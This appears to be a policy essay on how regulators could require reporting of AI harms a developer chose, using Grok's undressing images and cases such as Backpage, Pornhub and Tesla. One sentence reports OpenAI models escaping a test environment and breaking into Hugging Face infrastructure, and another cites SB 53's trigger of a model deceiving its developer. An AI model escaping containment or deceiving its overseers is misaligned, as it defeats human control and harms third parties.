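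The exception makes sense because the regulator offers leniency in exchange for information. A pilot who misread an instrument can explain how it happened and has good reason to avoid doing it again. A pilot who took a shortcut on purpose has less to teach, and a promise of leniency might encourage him to take another. In the 1970s the FAA complained that a broader immunity provision was preventing it from enforcing its rules properly.

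The same exchange can work for accidental failures in AI. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the break-in to the public and the EU's AI Office. The disclosure was embarrassing, but nobody at OpenAI had wanted the break-in, and the company didn't have to give up a product to prevent another.

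A developer that has chosen a harm has much less to gain from reporting it. An honest report would disqualify it from leniency on the aviation model, and the obvious remedy would be to withdraw something it wants to sell. It might do better to report the harm as an accident. A regulator could discourage this by asking on the reporting form whether anyone at the company had approved the behaviour. A false answer would then be a separate offence.

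*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Wei and Heim found that reporting schemes seldom both help an industry learn and hold companies to account, because people won't volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it. They suggest separate systems for the two goals. Regulators could then reserve leniency for accidents and require companies to report harms they chose.

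### Five definitions of a reportable event

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, published *Defining AI incidents and related terms* to help countries use compatible definitions. The paper counts an event as an AI incident if the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm, including a violation of human rights, so an incident can occur without a malfunction. But the definition doesn't oblige anyone to report incidents.

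The EU AI Act uses a similar list of harms but defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to one of them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a function "not performing as intended" or a system that falls short of the performance its provider stated in the technical documentation. On that reading, a company would have to report nudification only if it had promised a filter to prevent it and that filter failed.

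Parts of the draft also support a broader reading. The Commission wants to follow the OECD wherever possible, and one of the draft's examples of a reportable infringement is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender. The example doesn't require that the exclusion surprised the provider. The Commission could settle the question by stating in the final guidance that harm from intended behaviour counts.

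The incident-reporting duty in the EU AI Act's *Article 73* applies only to high-risk AI systems. The law firm Arthur Cox's list of the main high-risk areas includes employment, education and law enforcement, but not image generation. The duty also hasn't started yet. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvia's central bank give the new starting dates as December 2027 for those areas and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

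Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice, whose safety chapter xAI has signed, gives them 15 days to report an infringement of fundamental rights. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that the Code is voluntary, although the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the Act. The duty uses the same definition of a serious incident, and it's unclear whether Grok's image editor would count as part of a model it covers.

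California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. The term covers catastrophic harm; injuries or deaths that result from the theft of a model or a loss of control over it; and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Any developer would want to prevent most of these events.

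American product safety law is better suited to harm that a company designed. Manufacturers, distributors and retailers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) when they have information suggesting that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Under the CPSC's regulations, a product can be defective even if its maker built it exactly to specification, so a toy company can't use that as a reason not to report a dangerous toy.

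The duty to report CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) depends only on the material. It covers both recordings of real children and AI-generated images that look real, even if the platform's own model made them.

| Rule | Did it cover the Grok images of December 2025 and January 2026? | Who must report? | By when? | Does it matter that the tool worked as designed? |
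|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition | Yes, where they violated someone's rights | Nobody | No deadline | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Provider | 15 days, or less for deaths and widespread infringements | Probably, under the draft guidance |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Unclear | Developer | Without undue delay; 15 days under the Code for rights infringements | Probably, if the same reading applies |
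| California's SB 53 | No | Developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not for catastrophic harm, but the other triggers describe unwanted events |
| CPSC hazard reports | Almost certainly not | Manufacturer, distributor or retailer | 24 hours after obtaining the information, with up to 10 working days to investigate first | No |
| NCMEC reports | Only images that meet the federal definition of CSAM | Online platform | As soon as reasonably possible after it learns of them | No |

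The two American duties that apply regardless of the company's intentions are the least suited to Grok in other respects. The CPSC deals with physical injuries from consumer goods, so an image editor that humiliates people falls outside its usual work. The NCMEC duty doesn't cover images of adults, and it probably excludes many of the pictures of children in swimwear because the federal definition requires sexually explicit conduct. The law also lets the platform decide most of what a report contains, so a company could report an image without mentioning that its own model made it.

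None of these rules clearly required xAI to tell a regulator that its product was undressing women on X. Researchers and journalists supplied most of that information instead.

### What 1,331 incidents record about developers

Public databases include incidents that companies haven't reported, so they could in principle show how often developers choose the harm. Jiao and colleagues' October 2026 study of incidents involving children took 1,143 of its 1,331 cases from the OECD's incident monitor and the rest from two other public databases. Two researchers classified each case by the kind of harm and by one "primary failure mode", the mechanism most directly involved.

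| Type of failure | Incidents | Largest category within it |
|---|---|---|
| How people and organisations deployed the system | 779 (59%) | Violation of contextual norms (398), such as a chatbot discussing adult topics with 13-year-olds |
| Misuse | 297 (22%) | Malicious use (228) |
| Behaviour of the model | 196 (15%) | Poor reliability (128) |
| Handling of private data | 59 (4%) | Leaks of private information |

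A third of the incidents involved sexualised depictions of children or sexual exploitation. Jiao and colleagues attributed only 100 of these 447 cases mainly to malicious use. They attributed 138 to violations of contextual norms and 78 to companies or institutions breaking rules. They concluded that controlling only misuse would miss most of the problem.

These categories can't reliably record a developer's choice. Jiao and colleagues take the term "failure mode" from safety engineering, where it means the way a system "departs from intended function". In one of their worked examples, from 2023, students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used a commercial nudification app on photographs of their classmates. The study classifies the cause as malicious use, which describes the students fairly but leaves the app's maker out of the count, even though the app did what it was sold to do. The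 study lists the lack of restrictions on the tool only as a contributing factor and leaves it out of the statistics.

Some categories come closer to identifying harms that developers chose. Jiao and colleagues attribute 146 incidents to overreliance or to designs that misleadingly make software seem human, including the death of Sewell Setzer, the boy in the Character.AI case. This category identifies a design feature, but not whether the company knew it was dangerous. The 227 cases of rule-breaking could include both deliberate decisions and poor administration. Jiao and colleagues also didn't record which company made each product, so nobody can use their data to check whether the same product kept causing harm after a warning.

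Adding a category for intent wouldn't help much. The researchers already disagreed most often over boundaries such as the one between improper and malicious use, and news stories rarely reveal what managers knew. Databases could instead record facts that outsiders can check, such as whether the company advertised the function, whether its rules allowed it, when it first received a specific warning and what it changed afterwards. Someone studying chosen harm could then look for products where the company advertised the function, received an early warning and changed nothing.

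Jiao and colleagues want mandatory reports that include the child's age group and whether the child used the system or only appeared in its output. They write that no mandatory channel exists for child-related AI incidents. They overlook the duty to report to NCMEC, though it covers only a narrow part of what they studied.

### Reports triggered by outcomes

A better trigger for reporting chosen harms would be the product's output. A developer would have to report once its product had made a certain number of pictures that met an outside standard, such as sexual images of identifiable adults made without their consent. It would have to do so even if it didn't consider this a malfunction. Wei and Heim also define incidents by their effects, and include near misses.

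The NCMEC duty already works like this for CSAM. China has a much broader version. Wei and Heim report that its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to report "illegal content" to the government. In China that can include political speech, so other countries have good reason to define reportable outputs narrowly.

Companies may object that reporting would incriminate them. In the United States, the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination protects individuals, not corporations. Companies have some protection in the EU, where the Court of Justice's 1989 *Orkem* ruling lets the Commission demand facts and documents but not force a company to admit an infringement. A company should therefore have to report how many pictures its product made and when it found out, but not whether it broke the law. The CPSC similarly lets a company report a hazard while denying that its product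 is defective.

This solves the legal problem but not the commercial one, because victims' lawyers may still obtain the report. A company will compare that risk with the penalty for not reporting, so the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the risk.

A separate report for every picture would overwhelm a regulator, but this problem is easier to prevent. Companies should file one report when they pass a threshold and then update it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced 190 sexualised images a minute. Even if only one in 100 showed a real person without consent, Grok would have passed a threshold of 1,000 such images in about nine hours.

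The more serious weakness is that a company can avoid looking for harm. American law, for example, doesn't require platforms to search for CSAM. A reporting duty based on outcomes needs a second trigger, such as a credible outside complaint, that obliges the company to check.

### Notices when a safeguard is removed

Regulators could also require a developer to notify them when it removes or weakens a safeguard or launches a permissive mode, even if no one has yet been harmed. The notice would describe the change, the expected risks and any remaining protection, but the developer wouldn't need permission to go ahead.

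Existing laws cover parts of this. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its published safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the framework concerns catastrophic risks. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks before they launch functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Neither law requires a specific notice when a company removes a filter from an image editor.

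Filing such a notice does little to incriminate a company, because most permissive modes are lawful and customers can already see them. But the notice does establish a date by which the company knew what it was changing. Companies will dislike this because it helps investigators.

Developers may change a system prompt several times a week, so a notice for every edit would be useless. They could send a fixed set of 1,000 requests to each new version and notify the regulator if the product fulfilled at least 50 more of them than at the last notice. Measuring from the last notice, not the last version, would stop a company from avoiding notice by splitting one large change into many small ones. The regulator would need to replace some of the requests regularly so that developers couldn't tune their products to the test.

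This test would miss some important decisions. In December 2025, for example, xAI opened image editing on X to every account holder, possibly without changing the share of requests that Grok fulfilled. The duty should therefore also cover large expansions of access to functions with known risks.

Officials could misuse the notices to pressure companies over lawful content they dislike, such as erotica or political satire. Publishing the notices, along with any response from the regulator, would make such pressure harder to hide.

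### Regular counts of harmful outputs

A regulator learns little from a single incident report about a product that causes harm every day. It could require the company to count violations regularly by drawing a random sample of outputs, classifying them under an outside standard and publishing the result. If the company checked 10,000 outputs and found 200 violations, the true rate would probably lie between 1.7% and 2.3%.

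California has adopted a limited form of this for companion chatbots. From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, whether or not anything went wrong. But a falling number could mean either that fewer users were in crisis or that the software missed more of them, so a regulator would also need to test how well the software detects crises.

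Companies could manipulate a count by choosing a quiet week, leaving out one subscription tier or training the classifier to be lenient. The regulator can prevent much of this by choosing the dates, requiring separate figures for each mode and having someone independent reclassify part of the sample. To protect private requests, the reviewers should see as little identifying information as possible.

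In the United States, companies could challenge the duty as compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably couldn't require social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A requirement to report the number of images that meet a legal definition of non-consensual intimate imagery is easier to defend, because the company doesn't have to take a position on a political controversy. That defence is weaker for categories that depend more on opinion.

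### Reports from victims and outsiders

People outside the company have no product to protect, and most can report without incriminating anyone. Wei and Heim found that other industries benefit from collecting reports from several groups. In one study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7%.

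The public can already report harms through several official channels. The CPSC runs a public database where consumers can report dangerous products, and SB 53 requires California to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. The European Commission has opened an online complaint tool for AI systems that its AI Office supervises. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act gives victims a faster remedy because platforms must remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, as Mai and colleagues explain. But the request goes to the platform, so a regulator may never learn that the platform's own tool made the image. Lawmakers could require platforms to tell regulators the number of such cases.

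Independent databases can't fill the gap alone. Wei and Heim note that most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and that such databases often lack the details needed to understand what happened. A victim usually has the picture and the date, while the company has the records of the request, the account and the model version. A regulator that receives complaints therefore needs the power to demand those records.

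Reporting channels open to anyone can attract false or coordinated complaints. For example, a politician's supporters could report a satirical picture thousands of times. Counting distinct pictures and complainants would help, as would asking for a link or screenshot, except in cases of child sexual abuse material, which people shouldn't copy. Companies can also manipulate the process by hiding the complaint form or rejecting valid reports, so victims should be able to complain directly to the regulator.

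Outsiders can report only what they see. Because Grok replied publicly on X, women saw many pictures it had made of them and could complain. If someone makes the same picture in a private app and keeps it, the victim doesn't see it and can't report it, so regulators would have to learn about it from the company's own counts or by testing the app themselves.

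## What has made platforms withdraw features they wanted to keep

Prosecutors, card networks, private claimants and safety regulators have all made companies give up features that the companies knew hurt people but wanted to keep. Some companies removed a single function within days, while others closed a whole service, including its lawful uses, after years of pressure.

### Backpage and FOSTA

Backpage, a classified advertising site, earned most of its money from sex advertisements. In 2015 Visa and Mastercard stopped handling its payments after an Illinois sheriff wrote to them. Backpage kept the advertisements by making some free and accepting other forms of payment. In 2016 Section 230 shielded it from a lawsuit by trafficking victims. In January 2017 a Senate investigation found that the company had deleted words suggesting illegal activity from advertisements before publishing them.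 Backpage then closed its adult section in the United States, but many advertisers moved to its dating section.

Federal agents seized Backpage on 6 April 2018, about 18 months after the first arrests of its executives. Five days later President Trump signed FOSTA, which removed some of Section 230's protection in trafficking cases and made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Prosecutors had already closed Backpage under older laws, although people often credit FOSTA with closing it.

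Prosecutors then rarely charged anyone with the new crime. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that the Department of Justice had brought one case under the section creating the crime by March 2021, and that no court had awarded a victim damages under that section. Officials said the law was new and older statutes worked well. The auditors also found that gathering evidence had become harder, partly because sites had moved abroad and adopted more complex payment systems.

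FOSTA's larger effect was to make platforms cautious. Craigslist closed its personals section within two days of the Senate's vote, although many of the advertisements came from people looking for a date. Sex workers lost places to advertise and to check clients before meeting them. In *Erased* (2020), Blunt and Wolf surveyed 98 online sex workers. Nearly three quarters reported less financial stability, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The sample was small and came largely through activist networks. The survey also can't separate the law's effects from those of the Backpage seizure five days earlier.

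### Card networks and Pornhub

Card networks can act faster than a court because they only have to end a contract. On 4 December 2020 the New York Times published an article about videos of child abuse and rape on Pornhub, and Visa and Mastercard said they would review their dealings with the site. On 8 December Pornhub stopped accepting uploads from unverified users. Both networks stopped processing its payments on 10 December. On 14 December Pornhub removed all videos uploaded by unverified users, reducing its collection from about 13 million videos to about 4 million.

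The order of events suggests card payments mattered, but the article, the politicians who responded to it and the card networks all put pressure on Pornhub within ten days. Pornhub made its first change before the networks cut off payments, so it may have been trying to prevent that. Visa said in 2022 that it had still not restored payments on the parent company's sites with user-uploaded videos. A company that remains cut off after making the requested changes has less reason to make more.

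Civitai, a site where people share image-generation models, faced similar pressure in May 2025. Its card processor withdrew, and within days the site banned all models and images of real people. Civitai said that prospective payment partners required the ban, but it also cited new laws. Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act that month. The ban made add-ons for making fake nudes harder to find, but it also removed models that people used for harmless portraits and parody.

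Card networks have less influence over a service that doesn't depend on them, as Backpage showed in 2015. The networks also don't have to hear the other side or publish their reasons. A federal appeals court held that the sheriff who wrote to the card companies had violated the First Amendment by threatening them. A regulator that wants to use this kind of pressure therefore needs a law that authorises it.

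### A lawsuit against Omegle and a recall by Tesla

Omegle connected strangers at random for video chats. In November 2021 a young woman sued the site, which had matched her at age 11 with a man who went on to abuse her for years. The next summer a judge let her claims about the site's design proceed, reasoning that Omegle could have designed its service not to match children with adults. The parties settled, and the site closed in November 2023. Her lawyer said the closure was a term of the settlement. The founder blamed the financial and psychological strain of running the site and fighting misuse.

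Omegle's closure is unusually direct evidence that a lawsuit ended a product, although the founder's explanation suggests that other factors contributed. Random matching was the whole service, so Omegle couldn't remove it and keep operating. Many adults who had used the site lawfully also lost access to it.

Tesla's "rolling stop" function was much easier to remove. It let cars running a test version of the company's driver-assistance software roll through stop signs at some junctions at up to 5.6 miles an hour. Tesla designed it to do this, and drivers could choose it. The US road safety regulator met the company on 10 and 19 January 2022, and on 20 January Tesla agreed to recall nearly 54,000 cars. It disabled the function with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries that the function had caused.

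American law lets the regulator order a recall for an unreasonable safety risk, without waiting for a crash or proving what Tesla intended. The feature broke a clear traffic rule and probably earned Tesla little. A developer would resist harder if a feature brought in subscribers. But an AI company that runs its model on its own servers could disable a feature at least as quickly as Tesla did.

| Case | What the company lost | Time taken | Who else bore a cost | Other pressures at the time |
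|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpage | The whole site | 18 months from the first arrests | Sex workers | Senate inquiry, lawsuits and a bill in Congress |
| Pornhub | Most of its videos | 10 days from the article | Performers with lawful videos on unverified accounts | News coverage and politicians |
| Civitai | All models of real people | Days | People making lawful likenesses | New laws |
| Omegle | The whole site | 2 years from the lawsuit | Adults using it lawfully | News coverage and moderation costs |
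| Tesla | One driving function | 10 days from the first meeting | Almost nobody | None obvious |

### Which pressure changed Grok?

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so a day later. Malaysia's regulator had already sent two notices and complained that X's replies relied on users to report abuse. Neither government could block only Grok's image editing, so people also lost access to Grok for homework or translation unless they used a virtual private network. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X promised further safeguards. Indonesia did the same on 1 February, on the condition that it could block Grok again.

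Investigations elsewhere have taken much longer. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). California's attorney general began an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. The European Commission announced a formal case on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). French police, who were already investigating X, searched its Paris office on 3 February with help from Europol, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026).

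| Authority | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Indonesia | Access restored on conditions, 1 February |
| Malaysia | Access restored, 23 January |
| United Kingdom | Investigation open but narrower since 14 October, with no provisional finding by then |
| European Union | Investigation undecided on 3 December |
| France | Investigating judges in charge since May |
| California | Cease-and-desist letter, 16 January |

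When X introduced its paywall on 8 January, Ofcom had already contacted the company, but no country had blocked Grok. By the time X announced its limits on editing real people on 14 January, two countries had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened a case and California was opening one. Rankin (2026), in *EU launches inquiry into X over sexually explicit images*, reported that the later limits followed pressure from European regulators. The law firm CMS, in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, described X as acting under mounting pressure from several regulators.

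These dates don't show which pressure mattered most. Public anger and the prospect of losing advertisers may also have influenced X. The EU's formal case and the French search came after both changes, so they can't have caused either one, although X may have expected the case and the search. The blocks also came too late to have caused the paywall. The best evidence that law influenced xAI is that the company promised to block some images only where they were illegal.

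### What the investigations have produced since

After the January limits, Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), citing Wired, reports that in June dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website, and that guides to getting round the limits were circulating publicly.

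Ofcom's powers cover only part of the product. The regulatory database Digital Policy Alert records that in February Ofcom concluded that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this case, which left it to investigate X. Ofcom also announced an audit that month, in which its researchers would test X, and Grok on X, from Ofcom-managed accounts and devices. This was closer to an inspection than a review of X's paperwork, but the public announcement gave X a chance to prepare.

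The investigation clearly led to one change. Ofcom found that some accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults could still open pornography on X. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), X fixed this immediately when Ofcom raised it. The fault had little to do with the Grok images, and X had probably not wanted it, so the quick repair is weak evidence of how X would treat a feature it wanted to keep. Ofcom then stopped examining X's duties to protect children from harmful content, without making a finding on them. It is still investigating X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

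The French case puts individuals at risk as well as companies. Musk did not attend questioning on 20 April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported that in May prosecutors asked investigating judges to place him, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. Vergnolle links to a report in Le Monde that prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to raise X's value. If proved, this suspicion would support a finding of purpose, or at least knowledge. X has denied wrongdoing and called the search of its office political.

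### When a fine is only a price

A company can treat a fine as a business cost if the expected penalty is smaller than the profit the feature earns before somebody stops it. The expected penalty is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

The invented image editor earns $24 million a year from people who use it to undress others in photographs. In this example, the company's total revenue is $1 billion a year, and an investigation lasts two years and has a 30% chance of ending in the maximum fine. The company keeps the feature throughout and earns $48 million from it. The percentages in the table are the legal maximums, and everything else is invented.

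| | EU Digital Services Act (6%) | EU AI Act (7%) | UK Online Safety Act (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $60 million | $70 million | $100 million |
| Expected penalty at a 30% chance | $18 million | $21 million | $30 million |
| Profit from the feature over two years | $48 million | $48 million | $48 million |
| Chance of a fine needed to cancel the profit | 80% | 69% | 48% |

Under all three laws, the company would expect to earn more from the feature than it would lose in fines. A regulator could change this by making a fine more likely or by acting sooner. The feature makes a profit of $2 million a month, so an expected penalty of $18 million would cancel out nine months' profit, and the company would gain nothing by keeping the feature if the regulator could end it within that time. Ofcom's investigation of X has already lasted almost eleven months.

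Daily penalties are harder for a company to treat as a price, because they continue until it complies. The Digital Services Act allows the European Commission to charge up to 5% of average daily turnover when a company disobeys certain decisions. The maximum in the example would be about $137,000 a day, roughly twice what the feature earns in a day. The Commission must first issue such a decision, so a slow investigation delays this penalty as well.

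The calculation leaves out legal fees, lost advertisers and damage to a company's reputation, which all make a harmful feature less attractive. It also assumes managers care only about average profit. A small chance of prison may worry an executive much more than a likely fine that shareholders would pay.

The available figures can't show whether xAI made such a calculation. Clubic reports that SpaceX's share-offering document estimated the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million. The EU had fined X €120 million in December 2025 over other matters, including its paid blue check marks, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. A company that publishes an estimate of its legal risk and keeps the product on sale has evidently decided it can bear that risk. But nobody outside the company knows how much of Grok's income came from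 abusive images, or whether a fine of either size would exceed it.

Fines work better when a company can obey the law cheaply. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks, plus £30,000 for not answering a request for information. The provider then introduced the checks, which it could do without giving up its main product. X also agreed to correct its violations of the Digital Services Act. The European Commission approved its plan in July, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026), more than seven months after the €120 million fine.

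### The first days of the EU's nudification ban

When the EU's ban on nudification tools took effect on 2 December 2026, nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy, according to an analysis by Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that the tenth site, which was subject to Estonian law, appeared to be offline, but nobody has established that the ban was the reason.

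A site can be online without breaking the ban if it reliably obtains consent from the people shown. These sites mostly asked users to tick a box saying they had consent. The researchers uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Because the person was not real, the test didn't produce an image the ban covers, and a site could claim to treat photographs of real people differently. Mantzarlis suggests letting approved testers use donated photographs of real people, or giving regulators full access to how the sites process uploads.

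The European Commission began with the companies that help people find nudification apps. It described app stores as often the main way people reach these apps, and search engines as another. On the first day, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the apps from spreading through their services. These were requests for information, not findings that anyone had broken the law.

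Search engines may matter more than app stores for tools that openly advertise nudification. The Dutch support organisation Offlimits (2025) found no apps in either store specifically for making nude images, but Google's first results led to pages that compared and promoted nudification websites. The face-swap study suggests that the stores still distribute apps with the same ability under less obvious names.

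National authorities will have to deal with most of the smaller sites, and some are not ready. Austria had not named an authority to enforce the ban, according to the Green politicians quoted in APA-OTS's *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), and Ireland's AI office was only five months old. The Green politicians also criticised Google, Visa and Mastercard over their part in the business. A count from the first day is weak evidence of how well the ban will eventually work, but the companies had known the date since July, and most of these sites evidently had not expected consequences on the first morning.

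### Displacement to other services

Closing a service helps less if its users move to another one. 404 Media reported in July 2025 that after Civitai banned models of real people, users copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face prohibits non-consensual sexual imagery, but AI Forensics found that only 3% of the small applications it examined on the site checked their own output, according to The Next Web. The copied models are unusually good evidence of displacement because the same files appeared on a new site, though they don't show how many people used them there.

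The evidence from MrDeepFakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes that closed in May 2025, is less clear. When Cui and colleagues studied 4chan in early 2026, 55.8% of the material they identified showed people who weren't celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. MrDeepFakes had allowed only celebrities, so its closure might have pushed some users to a site with fewer limits. But image generators had also become much easier to use, and the earlier studies covered different websites. Cui and colleagues conclude that moderating one platform isn't enough. They also found that a small group of active producers kept the community going, so removing those people might achieve more than closing another website.

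Companies can also withdraw from one country and keep operating elsewhere. In November 2025 Australia's online safety regulator announced that the British-based provider of three widely used nudification services had blocked Australians after the regulator took action, as Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators* reported. The block protects Australians from local users who don't know how to hide their location, but not from users abroad, such as a woman's former partner who lives overseas.

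Nearly four months after authorities seized the deepfake site CFAKE in June 2026, searches for ten members of the European Parliament still returned results from it. The results no longer lead to pictures, but they still link the politicians' names with pornography. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove every result for a domain as soon as authorities seize it.

Closures can still help, because some people will give up when the easiest tool disappears, particularly teenagers who wouldn't install a model at home. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reported that visits to ten leading sites rose by 4% in the six months to October 2025. To measure the effect of the EU's ban, researchers could use the October figures as a baseline and compare visits from inside and outside the EU over the next year. They would need to follow new sites as well as the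 original ten, and allow for people who hide their location. Since traffic had been rising, even a halt in growth could indicate some success.

### The cost to lawful adult material

Companies under pressure often remove more than they need to, because checking each item takes time and a broad ban is easier to explain to a bank. Pornhub removed roughly nine million videos because their uploaders had not verified their accounts, without finding that all of the videos were abusive. Some showed crimes, and others came from adults who had filmed themselves willingly. No public count separates the two groups, so the share of lawful videos is unknown.

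In July 2025 the games website itch.io hid all its adult games from search after an activist group complained to payment companies about games depicting rape and incest. Mastercard said it had not required restrictions on any game. Itch.io restored free adult games to its search pages about a week later while it looked for payment companies willing to handle paid ones. In the meantime, developers whose erotic games didn't depict rape or incest also lost customers.

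Supporters of broad removals can argue that victims shouldn't have to wait while a company sorts millions of files. That is a good reason to hide uncertain material first and review it afterwards, as long as the review takes place. Independent reviewers could check a random sample of the removed files. If 600 of 1,000 sampled videos were lawful, the company would know its rule was too broad, and it could restore material from people who prove their age and consent.
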